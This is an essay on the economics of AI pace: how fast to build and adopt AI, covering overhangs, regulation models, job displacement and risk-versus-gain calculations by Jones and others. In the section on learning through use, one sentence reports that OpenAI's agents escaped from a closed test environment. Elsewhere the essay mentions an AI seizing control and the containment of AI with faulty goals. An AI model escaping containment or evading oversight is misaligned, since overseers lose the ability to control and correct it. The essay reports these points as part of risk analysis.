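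In Binder's version of the stopping rule, how long developers should wait depends heavily on m, the yearly chance of another disaster that ends civilisation. Suppose safety research removes 10% of the AI risk a year. If m is the nuclear figure, developers should wait until the AI risk is down to 0.01%. If m is 0.15%, they should wait until the risk is about 1.5%, and if m is 0.7%, until it is 6.5%. All of these thresholds are below Hinton's 10% to 20%. Outside dangers become a strong reason to hurry only if safety research is very slow. If it removes just 1% of the AI risk a year, the threshold for an m of 0.7% rises to 41%.

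By one argument, unknown dangers are larger than any of these estimates. Astronomers see an enormous number of stars but no sign of civilisations spreading among them, so something must usually prevent it. In *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Kenzi Amodei reasons that this obstacle is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that took over the galaxy would be as visible as its makers would have been. If the obstacle still lies ahead of us, other dangers deserve more weight. But the obstacle may be behind us, perhaps in the origin of life, and an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet, so the argument is too uncertain to base a timetable for AI on.

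### Passing through the dangerous period faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a general argument that faster progress can lower the risk of catastrophe, by which they mean human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, from any human-made cause. They start by assuming that the hazard each year depends only on how advanced technology is. The total hazard is then the yearly hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent at that level, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time at every level and so lowers the total.

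This holds even if the next level is more dangerous than the present one. Speeding up would raise the hazard for a while, and people at the time might think it was a mistake. But they would have had to pass through that level anyway, and would leave it sooner.

The argument holds only if the world eventually becomes safer. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may only bring it forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because safety is a luxury good. As people grow richer, extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more for protection. They therefore expect the hazard to rise with technology at first and then fall, as pollution has done in some countries.

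Stopping progress for good would be fatal in this model, since any constant hazard, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe. At 0.1% a year, though, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half only after about 700 years. This is a reason not to stop forever, but it has little bearing on a pause of a year or two.

The gain from speed in their own example is also small. They assume that the hazard is 0.1% a year today and grows with technology by 2% a year, and that the chance of long-term survival is 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Staying at today's level for one extra year would lower it by less than 0.1 points. The delay would be worthwhile if safety research done in that year cut the risk from AI by even one point.

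The result reverses if safety policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology moves. Faster progress then raises the risk of catastrophe, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner show with a simple example. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time, and the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². The cumulative hazard is 1 / (1 − k) when k is below 1. With k at 0.5, the chance of surviving forever is 14%. With k at 0.9, it is about 0.005%, and when k is 1 or more, it is zero.

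Some protections against AI risks improve with AI itself, as when a stronger model finds software flaws for its users to fix. Others take time whatever the next model can do. Researchers need months to investigate an incident, and legislators need months to pass a law. The case for speed is therefore stronger where protection depends on wealth or technology than where it depends on people having enough time.

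Speed can also change total step hazard, the hazard from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly step hazard as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the years needed for the same progress, so the total stays the same. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total by about 41%, and if ζ is 0.5, it lowers the total by about 29%. A value above 1 is plausible for AI, because developers who advance faster have less time to learn what went wrong with one model before they train the next. In that case, a slowdown would reduce total step hazard as well.

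Good policy can have the opposite effect, because some protection covers many experiments at once. Monitoring a city's sewage for new viruses guards against leaks from all its laboratories, so it costs the same for two simultaneous experiments as for one. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list what someone must believe to prefer faster AI purely for the sake of survival. AI must speed up technology across the board. The hazard must come mainly from the state of technology, or at least rise not much more than proportionally with the speed of progress. Policymakers must strike the best balance between safety and consumption. The last condition is the hardest to accept. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that governments do far too little about such risks, even by the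 standards of people who care mostly about the near future.

The commentary *AI acceleration* uses their result to argue for going faster, comparing progress to crossing a dangerous area quickly instead of lingering there. People who climb ten steps of technology in five years instead of twenty spend a quarter as long in danger, but they still take all ten steps. Going faster helps when the risk depends on time spent, as in a neighbourhood with a high crime rate, but not when it comes from the steps themselves, as in a minefield.

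By December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner stated their conclusion differently, writing that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster technological progress brings both more consumption and more safety, but beyond it people have to choose between them. Whether AI development is above or below that rate remains an open question, and showing that some growth is safer than none doesn't answer it.

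### What piles up during a pause

A pause might also make later progress riskier. If companies stop training stronger models but keep buying chips, they will have far more compute when they resume, and progress may come in a jump. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. Better algorithms and more data can accumulate in the same way. Bostrom fears that the jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would not have had a chance to get used to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, a pause lasts until someone can build superintelligence on consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

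The size of the jump depends on how much compute speeds up research. Suppose compute quadruples every year and each quadrupling doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes. A one-year pause stops capability research but not chip building, and when it ends, companies use all their chips at once. A milestone that was T years away arrives after log₂(2^T + 1) years instead.

| Time to the milestone without a pause | Time to it with a one-year pause | Delay | Time spent on research after the pause |
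|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2 years | 2.3 years | 4 months | 16 months |
| 3 years | 3.2 years | 2 months | 26 months |

A year's pause therefore delays a milestone two years away by only four months, because developers then reach it in 16 months of work instead of 24. The overhang makes the pause less useful, but the dangerous system still doesn't arrive earlier than it would have without the pause.

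The faster progress that follows a slowdown leaves researchers less time to study each new system, but it also means people are exposed to each one for less time. Someone who thinks fast progress is safer because it shortens exposure therefore has little reason to worry about an overhang, which mainly frightens people who already think speed is dangerous.

The effect of a pause on risk depends heavily on whether chip building would continue. Nobody has paused frontier AI development, so the evidence is indirect. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Customers would also keep using existing models during a pause, so companies would still need chips to serve them, and fast-growing revenue would give companies a reason to keep buying.

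Investors are paying for future models as well as present ones, so a pause that they expected to last for years could reduce funding for new data centres. A pause of a few months would probably change little, because companies plan data centres well in advance. Algorithms are harder to hold back than chips, because researchers can keep having ideas and testing them on small models.

Plenty of new chips would not cause a jump in progress after a pause if compute were not the main constraint. Companies might lack the data or engineers to use the chips, or need months to make a much larger training run work. A jump also depends on companies being free to use all their chips at once. Gan shows that a company that waits a year could return to its original schedule, twelve months late, using one eighth of its compute for capability research instead of one half, and could use much of the rest for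 safety. The extra chips would then help, provided somebody holds the company to the slower schedule after the pause.

Another answer is to slow the growth of compute too. *Superintelligence* makes a case for this, which *Superintelligence 27* summarises. With more hardware, developers can build powerful AI by brute force without understanding it well, and smaller projects, which may care less about safety, can catch up. Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad on the impersonal view, which counts everyone who may ever live. If he was right, the overhang is as much a reason to include chips in a slowdown as to avoid one.

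### Speeding up protection and slowing down danger

All these arguments treat technology as if it advanced at a single speed. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes the alternative of holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer. He traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the idea and note that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes viruses easier to engineer may reduce the danger of pandemics more than speeding or slowing all research. Their case for faster growth gives no reason to avoid slowing particular parts of AI.

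In the worked example, this approach would lower the hazard through safety research without doubling the time people are exposed to it. It would also avoid much of the overhang, because nobody would have to leave chips idle.

Markets alone may not produce the right mix of technologies. In *Preparing for Launch*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that AI will not, by default, neutralise the risks it creates. They want the United States to shape AI's progress deliberately. IFP says too few projects use AI to build technology that helps defenders more than attackers.

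It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Bostrom asked whether it would be safer to create brain emulations, detailed software copies of human brains, before other kinds of advanced AI. Emulations might inherit human values, but research on them could help people build brain-like AI that doesn't. Even if emulations came first and went well, people would later face a second transition to AI. He concluded that emulations would probably make the first transition safer, but that their effect on total risk was unclear.

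Software security poses the same problem more immediately. A model that finds flaws for the people who maintain a program can also find them for people who want to break into it. Developers can't speed up only the defensive use, but they can decide who gets the model first. A few months' head start would let maintainers repair many flaws before attackers had the same tool, but only if the maintainers had enough staff to install the repairs in time.

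## Time for people and institutions to learn and adjust

Software maintainers need months to install fixes, and most people and organisations respond to new technology no faster. They take time to find out what harm it does, and more time to change how they work. Economists have modelled both delays, mostly to work out how quickly people should adopt AI, but their models also help show what happens when AI improves faster than people can respond.

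### When a better technology calls for slower use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. They consider harms such as disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. Some uses would be hard to reverse. For example, schools that have built their teaching around chatbots might be unable to remove them after learning that the chatbots harm students.

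In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether a disaster will follow, meaning that the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. If one does, the sectors using it suffer damage and some cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so sectors should switch gradually, starting with those that could do least harm. A sector should switch when

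N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are what the sector would produce this year with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it strikes if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the lasting loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which is the old output it has given up plus the damage in excess of its new output. The yearly damage is δ times N. The two technologies grow at rates g_N and g_O, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

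The lasting loss is larger when a technology improves faster, because misuse of a more capable technology does more damage. With a discount rate of 4%, the lasting loss is 71 times the first year's net damage if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. Faster improvement also puts the benefits further in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

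The table applies the formula to Acemoglu and Lensman's example. In it, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of all sectors cannot switch back, and damage is one to five times a sector's output.

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of a disaster | Sectors that should use a technology growing 2.6% a year | Sectors that should use one growing 3.8% a year |
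|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

The first sectors to adopt a technology should do so sooner if it grows faster, but after about 22 years fewer sectors should be using it than if it grew slowly. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, sectors should instead use a faster-growing technology more widely.

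The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate. The model breaks down if AI pushes growth above 4%, because future benefits then become infinite. It also counts only output, so it gives no special weight to the deaths of people waiting for a cure, which are Bostrom's main reason not to delay.

A more serious weakness for frontier AI is the assumption that the chance of a disaster doesn't depend on how capable the technology is. Three years without a disaster from models that could work for only a few minutes are weak evidence that models that can work for days are safe. The faster AI improves, the sooner a good safety record stops being reassuring.

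In the model, companies would adopt the new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, where a company's own loss is the square root of the damage to society, every sector adopts the technology after about 30 years at the lower growth rate and 40 at the higher one. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order because, for example, a social media platform can profit from disinformation that harms everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until people know more.

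The model takes the speed of improvement as given, so it gives a reason to use a fast-improving technology more cautiously but doesn't show that developers should improve it more slowly. If governments cannot limit use, slowing improvement might be a substitute.

### Finding harms by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harm as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that people may have to use AI in the real world to find out what harm it does. Researchers can test in a laboratory how a chatbot affects one student's essay, but not what happens when every student has one and schools change their exams. Having to learn through use generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner.

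Gans uses a model with two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that people notice in the first period equals the share of the economy using it. Let b be the benefit of full use in one period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and w the weight people give to the second period. If people can withdraw AI after finding harm, they should use it fully from the start as long as

b − μ × d + w × (1 − μ) × b > 0

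The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the benefit in the second period, which people receive only if no harm has appeared. Setting b = 1, d = 5 and w = 0.9 shows how much depends on being able to withdraw the technology.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first use if nobody can learn | Best first use if use reveals harm and people can withdraw AI | Best first use if use reveals harm and people cannot withdraw AI |
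|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 15% | Full | Full | 73% |
| 22% | None | Full | 44% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None | None |

If people can withdraw AI, learning through use makes it worth trying even when the risk is higher. If they can't, learning makes optimists more careful and can persuade moderate pessimists to use it a little.

Gans is persuasive about harms that appear quickly and stay small at first, such as a wave of fraud or a badly designed hiring tool, but some harms take much longer to appear. In an article for Business & Finance, he gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Both were useful and spread widely, but leaded petrol caused lead poisoning and Freon damaged the ozone layer. People learned this through use only after the harm was done, and governments eventually banned both products.

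Using an AI system is also a poor way to find out whether it would seize control, because people could not withdraw it if it did. Testing it in a closed environment is safer, though OpenAI's agents escaped from one.

Gans's argument favours using AI widely rather than improving it quickly. If people learn about a model by using it, they learn more the longer it stays in use. His reasoning would therefore support slower progress at the frontier with wide use of existing models over fast progress with little use.

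Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax because companies hold different beliefs about the risks, and the regulator cannot see those beliefs. A trial can reveal flaws in a product, but it would miss harms that appear only when millions of people change their behaviour.

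### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Both ways of learning matter if some harms appear through use and others only with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both together. Each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or using it more widely, and it cannot scale back down. The company knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator. It is also more eager than society to scale up, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or because others bear some of the harm.

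Their answer is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the scale of the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows at the time. The cap rises if use and waiting bring good news, and stays where it is if they bring bad news. Below the cap, the company does as it likes and pays no tax.

The regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly how eager it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore judge each policy by society's expected payoff under the worst possible combination of the company's knowledge and motives. They prove that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

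Suppose the regulator's own plan is to allow a scale of 10 this year, and 20 next year if nothing goes wrong. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than this plan, because the company has no private knowledge for it to use. So no policy can guarantee a better expected result than the plan's.

The company may know more, however. If its private tests show danger and it stops at 6, society does at least as well as under the plan, because a danger that stops an eager company should worry society even more. If the tests are reassuring, the company goes up to 10, as planned. The speed limit therefore never does worse than the plan.

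Other policies can match this guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to change partway through. For example, a tax on scaling up below the cap might make the company stop too early, and the regulator would then want to remove the tax. If the company expected that, the tax would influence it less.

The cap holds a company back even when it has good evidence that its technology is safe, so society loses benefits it could have had. A policy with the best worst case may not be the best on average. The model has only one company, so it leaves out the ground a company could lose to rivals by slowing down after a worrying test. The regulator must also be able to see how far the company has scaled up, which is hard when the most capable models stay inside the company.

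Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limits should be. In June 2026, they thought the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, since stronger systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a lot from them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a month later. After news of that kind, an adaptive cap should stay in place until people understand what happened.

The model also extends to cases where waiting gives people time to reduce the harm, by writing laws or doing safety research. The same kind of speed limit still gives the best guarantee, but the regulator has one more reason to go slowly.

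### Why the speed of automation decides who gets hurt

Many harms from AI will be reversible in principle but painful while people adjust. A new technology can make everyone richer in the end and still ruin some people's working lives, because workers take years to move to other jobs.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2022) estimates how slowly workers leave jobs affected by automation or trade. The 2024 revision fits its model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States. By 2007, the wages of people who held such jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% relative to those of similar workers in other occupations. The model reproduces that fall when only 2.7% of affected workers move to unaffected jobs each year. For workers competing with Chinese imports, the rate was 1.8%.

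Retirement also lets an occupation shrink without pushing people out. Suppose nobody new joins an occupation and 2.5% of its original workers retire each year, as they would if their ages were spread evenly over 40-year careers. If half the jobs disappear, a slower change pushes out fewer people.

| Time in which half the jobs disappear | Share of the original workers who move or retire in that time | Share of the original workers pushed out |
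|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 36% |
| 5 years | 23% | 27% |
| 10 years | 41% | 9% |
| 14 years | 52% | None |

The extent of automation is the same in every row, but the fast change pushes out more than a third of the workers and the slowest pushes out nobody. The slow route still hurts young people, because it closes the occupation to them for 14 years. Workers might move faster when their jobs are disappearing quickly, so the figures for the fastest changes may be too high.

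Lehr and Restrepo propose a temporary tax on automation. For routine jobs, they find the best tax would have been 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995 and, in the version that ends soonest, would then have fallen gradually to about 1% by 2020. Without the tax, automation cut the affected workers' income by 12% between 1985 and 2000, and their income recovered only by 2025. These workers were 1% to 3% worse off over their lifetimes, but would have been as much as 1% better off with the tax.

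Lehr and Restrepo also recommend phasing in reforms gradually. Colombia cut its tariffs by 37.5% over two years, starting in 1990. They find that it should still have had a quarter of the original tariffs ten years later, unless its workers could change jobs about seven times as fast as they did.

In the same work, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that slowing technological progress itself would have brought no overall gain, even without the tax. A small tax discourages only the uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, so it costs the economy little, whereas slower progress makes every use more expensive. In their model, faster progress is always beneficial once the best tax is in place.

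This is a strong argument for managing uptake rather than progress at the frontier, but it assumes that governments would introduce the tax in time. They find that without the tax, faster progress can help or hurt. Their estimate of no gain from slowing is for a change that took decades, and it may not hold for one that takes five years.

Beraja and Zorzi (2023) also argue that governments should slow automation, even if they don't care about inequality. Displaced workers need money early in the transition, while many of the gains from automation come later. Companies ignore this difference in timing when they decide how fast to automate, so they automate too much. Beraja and Zorzi find that the best speed is considerably lower than the market speed.

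### What has happened to office jobs

In November 2026, a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. Companies mostly left posts empty or never created them, rather than laying people off.

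That is the slow route in the table, in which people already in the occupation keep their jobs and newcomers can't get in. The unemployment rate can therefore look healthy while new graduates struggle. In March, Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute described unemployment as low overall but high among young college graduates, in slides on the labour market (Levanon, 2026).

The report treats AI only as a possible cause, and there are others. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), companies have also been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic and simplifying their operations. The size of the gap also depends on the trend. Levanon notes that the US working-age population has stopped growing, so the old trend in jobs would probably have slowed without AI. But this demographic change cannot explain why office jobs fell while other jobs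 grew.

Sweden shows the same split. The Swedish Trade Union Confederation compared unemployment in 369 occupations with a measure of how much of each occupation's work generative AI can do. According to Social Europe's *Sweden’s White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment*, registered unemployment rose 45% in white-collar occupations between November 2022 and July 2026, and fell 6% in blue-collar ones. In earlier downturns, blue-collar workers had suffered most.

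Among white-collar occupations, unemployment rose by 10% in the second-lowest quartile of exposure to AI, by 41% in the next quartile and by 47% in the highest. Comparing these groups gives better evidence than comparing office work with manual work, but most of the difference is between the first two groups. The authors warn that an economic downturn and higher interest rates arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT. In late 2022, the best public models could do only very short tasks, so AI is unlikely to have caused many job losses that early.

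According to IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026), companies surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million by 2032. They expect a net gain of 89 million jobs from all causes. But they also expect 14 in every 100 workers to need training they are unlikely to get, up from 11 in 2025. Of the jobs most similar to a declining job, 44% are declining too. Cashiers, the largest group losing jobs, have no similar job in the survey that employers expect to grow.

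In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast companies automate and how that affects demand for workers. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a qualification, which may take a year or more to earn, even for a worker who could already do the job.

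These are predictions by employers and consultants, who may be no better at forecasting jobs than Hinton was with radiologists. Their predictions are more useful on how hard it is to change jobs, because that depends on facts about today's work. The evidence suggests that AI is already reducing hiring of office workers, though nobody knows by how much.

### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Normal Tech, November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan say they think the pace at which AI transforms society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute).

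They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people who predict a century of progress in a few years forget the organisations, rules and professions that progress depends on. They think many critics of the AI industry make the same mistake when they treat slower improvement as the main way to keep people safe. They also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions from change. For example, they would ask how to make drug testing faster, while others ignore the delay or accept it.

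If they are right, the pace of frontier AI progress matters less for jobs and incomes than people on both sides think. A year's slowdown would do little for an office worker whose employer is still working out how to use last year's model. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* illustrates this by contrasting AI that can solve famous mathematical problems with a bank that still has no chatbot able to sort out a transfer.

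The same column gives a reason to doubt that the two speeds are separate. AI companies have spent so much on training that they need revenue soon, and Anthropic has started a joint venture that places its engineers inside other companies to speed up adoption. Replacing workers brings in money faster than redesigning their jobs, which preserves employment but takes more time and thought. So a race to build the most advanced AI may push companies towards the kind of automation that hurts more people. AI companies' revenue is also growing rapidly, which suggests that adoption is not very slow.

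Firms may also need to reorganise less to use more capable AI. They had to rebuild their work around earlier software, but an agent that can use the same programs, documents and email as an employee may fit into existing work. Nobody has shown that this happens on a large scale. If it does, advances in frontier AI would remove some of the delay that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan rely on.

They point out that most tests of AI research ability use tasks that a computer can mark. In their own tests, agents running frontier models attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. A company that wants AI to do its research doesn't need the consent of slow-moving customers or professions, so if later agents succeed, outside institutions would do little to slow the work.

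### Harms that need nobody's consent

Institutions can slow the spread of AI only where its use requires their approval. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system, and a bar association can object to AI lawyers. But criminals who use AI to break into a hospital's computers or commit fraud don't need approval, nor do people who use it to flood an election with false stories. Students didn't need it either when they started using chatbots before their schools had a policy.

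Slow institutions put people in danger during cyberattacks. An attacker can use a new model on the day it appears, but a defender has to test a repair, schedule it and install it on machines in use. Suppose each new model finds a fresh set of flaws, which attackers exploit immediately and defenders take three months to repair. If a new model comes once a year, the defenders' systems are exposed for a quarter of the time. If one comes every four months, they are exposed for three quarters of the time, and if one comes every three months or less, they are always exposed.

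Slowing the development of the most advanced AI would help more against cyberattacks than it would help office workers, because their employers are slow to adopt AI anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan acknowledge the danger and expect highly capable models to remain widely available, including to people who want to misuse them. They also note that users can undo the safety training of models that anyone can download. They therefore doubt that making models safe, or keeping them from people who would misuse them, can be enough.

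They want to add three kinds of protection. Developers should monitor and contain AI systems even if the systems' goals are faulty. Likely targets of attacks, such as power grids, should have better defences. Society should also become more resilient, so that successful attacks do less harm. They call resilience the most neglected of the three. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is resilient, as is a city with spare parts for its power grid.

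Resilience protects people whatever the pace of AI, and it would also help against ordinary accidents and hostile states. But it takes time to build, because hospitals have to rehearse and utilities have to order equipment that is slow to manufacture. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". That time is most useful where defences are weakest. Resilience would matter a great deal in the worldwide power cut that Hinton calls a Chernobyl. It would matter much less if people permanently lost control of AI, because it reduces the damage only when people can still recover.

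## How much risk the gains would justify

Suppose people agree that advanced AI would multiply everyone's income by ten, that it would have a 15% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting would change neither figure. They could still reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead, because extra money means more to some people than to others, and better forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

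### What a tenfold income is worth

Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs extra income against a risk of death by measuring both on one scale. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so that is about six years' consumption.

How much risk a person should accept depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility, where utility is a number for how good someone's life is. With a curvature of 1, called logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. With a curvature of 2 or more, no income can raise utility above a certain ceiling.

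Let c be a person's income as a multiple of today's US average, and let death count as zero. These three formulas all make a year at today's average worth 6:

- curvature 1: u(c) = 6 + ln(c)
- curvature 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c
- curvature 3: u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

If AI has a chance x of killing everyone and otherwise multiplies that income by ten, the gamble is worth taking if (1 − x) × u(10) > 6. With logarithmic utility, u(10) is 8.3, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. The illustrative table applies the same formulas to people with different starting incomes.

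| Present income | Highest acceptable risk, curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 30% | 26% | 31% |
| The US average | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Five times the US average | 23% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

An average American with logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1) should accept any risk in Hinton's range of 10% to 20%, while one with a curvature of 3 should accept no risk in that range. Infinite income would raise the highest acceptable risk only to 14% at a curvature of 2 and 7.7% at a curvature of 3. With logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable risk would be 100%, so a person should prefer even a tiny chance of infinite wealth to ordinary life. Jones finds that unappealing, and notes that much of economics assumes a curvature above 1.

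Jones also points out that poor people have more to gain from such a gamble than rich people. At half the average income, the choice of curvature hardly matters. But the formulas fail for the very poor. With a curvature of 2, they imply that life on less than a seventh of the average US income is worse than death, which is plainly wrong about the many people who live on that little. We therefore can't use numbers fitted to Americans to decide how much risk the whole world should accept.

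### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones next imagines a planner who decides for everyone how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of running it raises income by 10%, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year also brings a 1% chance of human extinction.

Running the AI for one more year gains everyone 10% of a year's consumption, in that year and every later one. It also risks a 1% chance of losing all those years, each worth six times a year's consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%. The planner therefore goes ahead. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their income, and the planner stops when

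value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

which here means when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

With logarithmic utility, the planner stops after 40 years, when income has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33%. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with income up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With a curvature of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with income up 27% and a total risk of 2%.

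If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and the planner never runs the AI, whatever the curvature. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody knows whether AI's actual risk is above or below that line.

Under logarithmic utility, a safer AI also leads to a higher total risk of extinction, because the planner runs it for longer. Halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% raises the total from 33% to 50%, and as the yearly risk falls towards zero, the total approaches 63%. With a curvature of 2, the planner never accepts a total above about 5.4%, however safe or dangerous the AI is. Few people would want a safer technology to increase the chance of extinction, which is another reason to doubt the logarithmic case.

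In this model, the danger comes with growth, as it does with a step hazard, so the planner chooses how far to take AI more than how fast.

### When AI also saves lives

In a second version, Jones assumes that adopting AI carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, income grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, income grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate stays the same or halves.

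| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk with 10% growth | With infinite income | With 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people whose utility has a ceiling, longer lives justify far more risk than any amount of money. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both raise people's chances of staying alive. Extra years of life also do not lose value the way extra income does.

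Jones's planner discounts the future by a net 1% a year, and the death rate adds another 1%, so the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life at a constant quality. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The planner should therefore accept a risk of up to 25% for the longer lives alone. At curvatures of 2 and 3, the extra income raises that limit by only a few percentage points.

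So someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not much longer lives has a weak case for accepting even the lowest risk in Hinton's range, unless their utility is close to logarithmic. The case for taking such risks depends mostly on medical advances that need more capable AI.

These limits apply only to a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Jones notes that it may be better to wait if safety work can lower the risk first. Tom Houlden explored waiting in a 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* on the EA Forum. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile for some of the values he tried.

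### What it is worth paying to lower the risk

Someone who thinks AI will arrive anyway can ask how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output when facing a death rate of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

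How much to spend also depends on how well spending reduces the risk. In his main case, AI carries a 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, and zero in a third of them, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. He assumed a risk of between zero and 2%, far below Hinton's estimate. With a range of zero to 10%, the average best amount rose to 20.7% of output.

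These figures leave out the welfare of future generations. When Jones gives future people a modest weight, equal to one extra generation as large as the present population, the best amount in his main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

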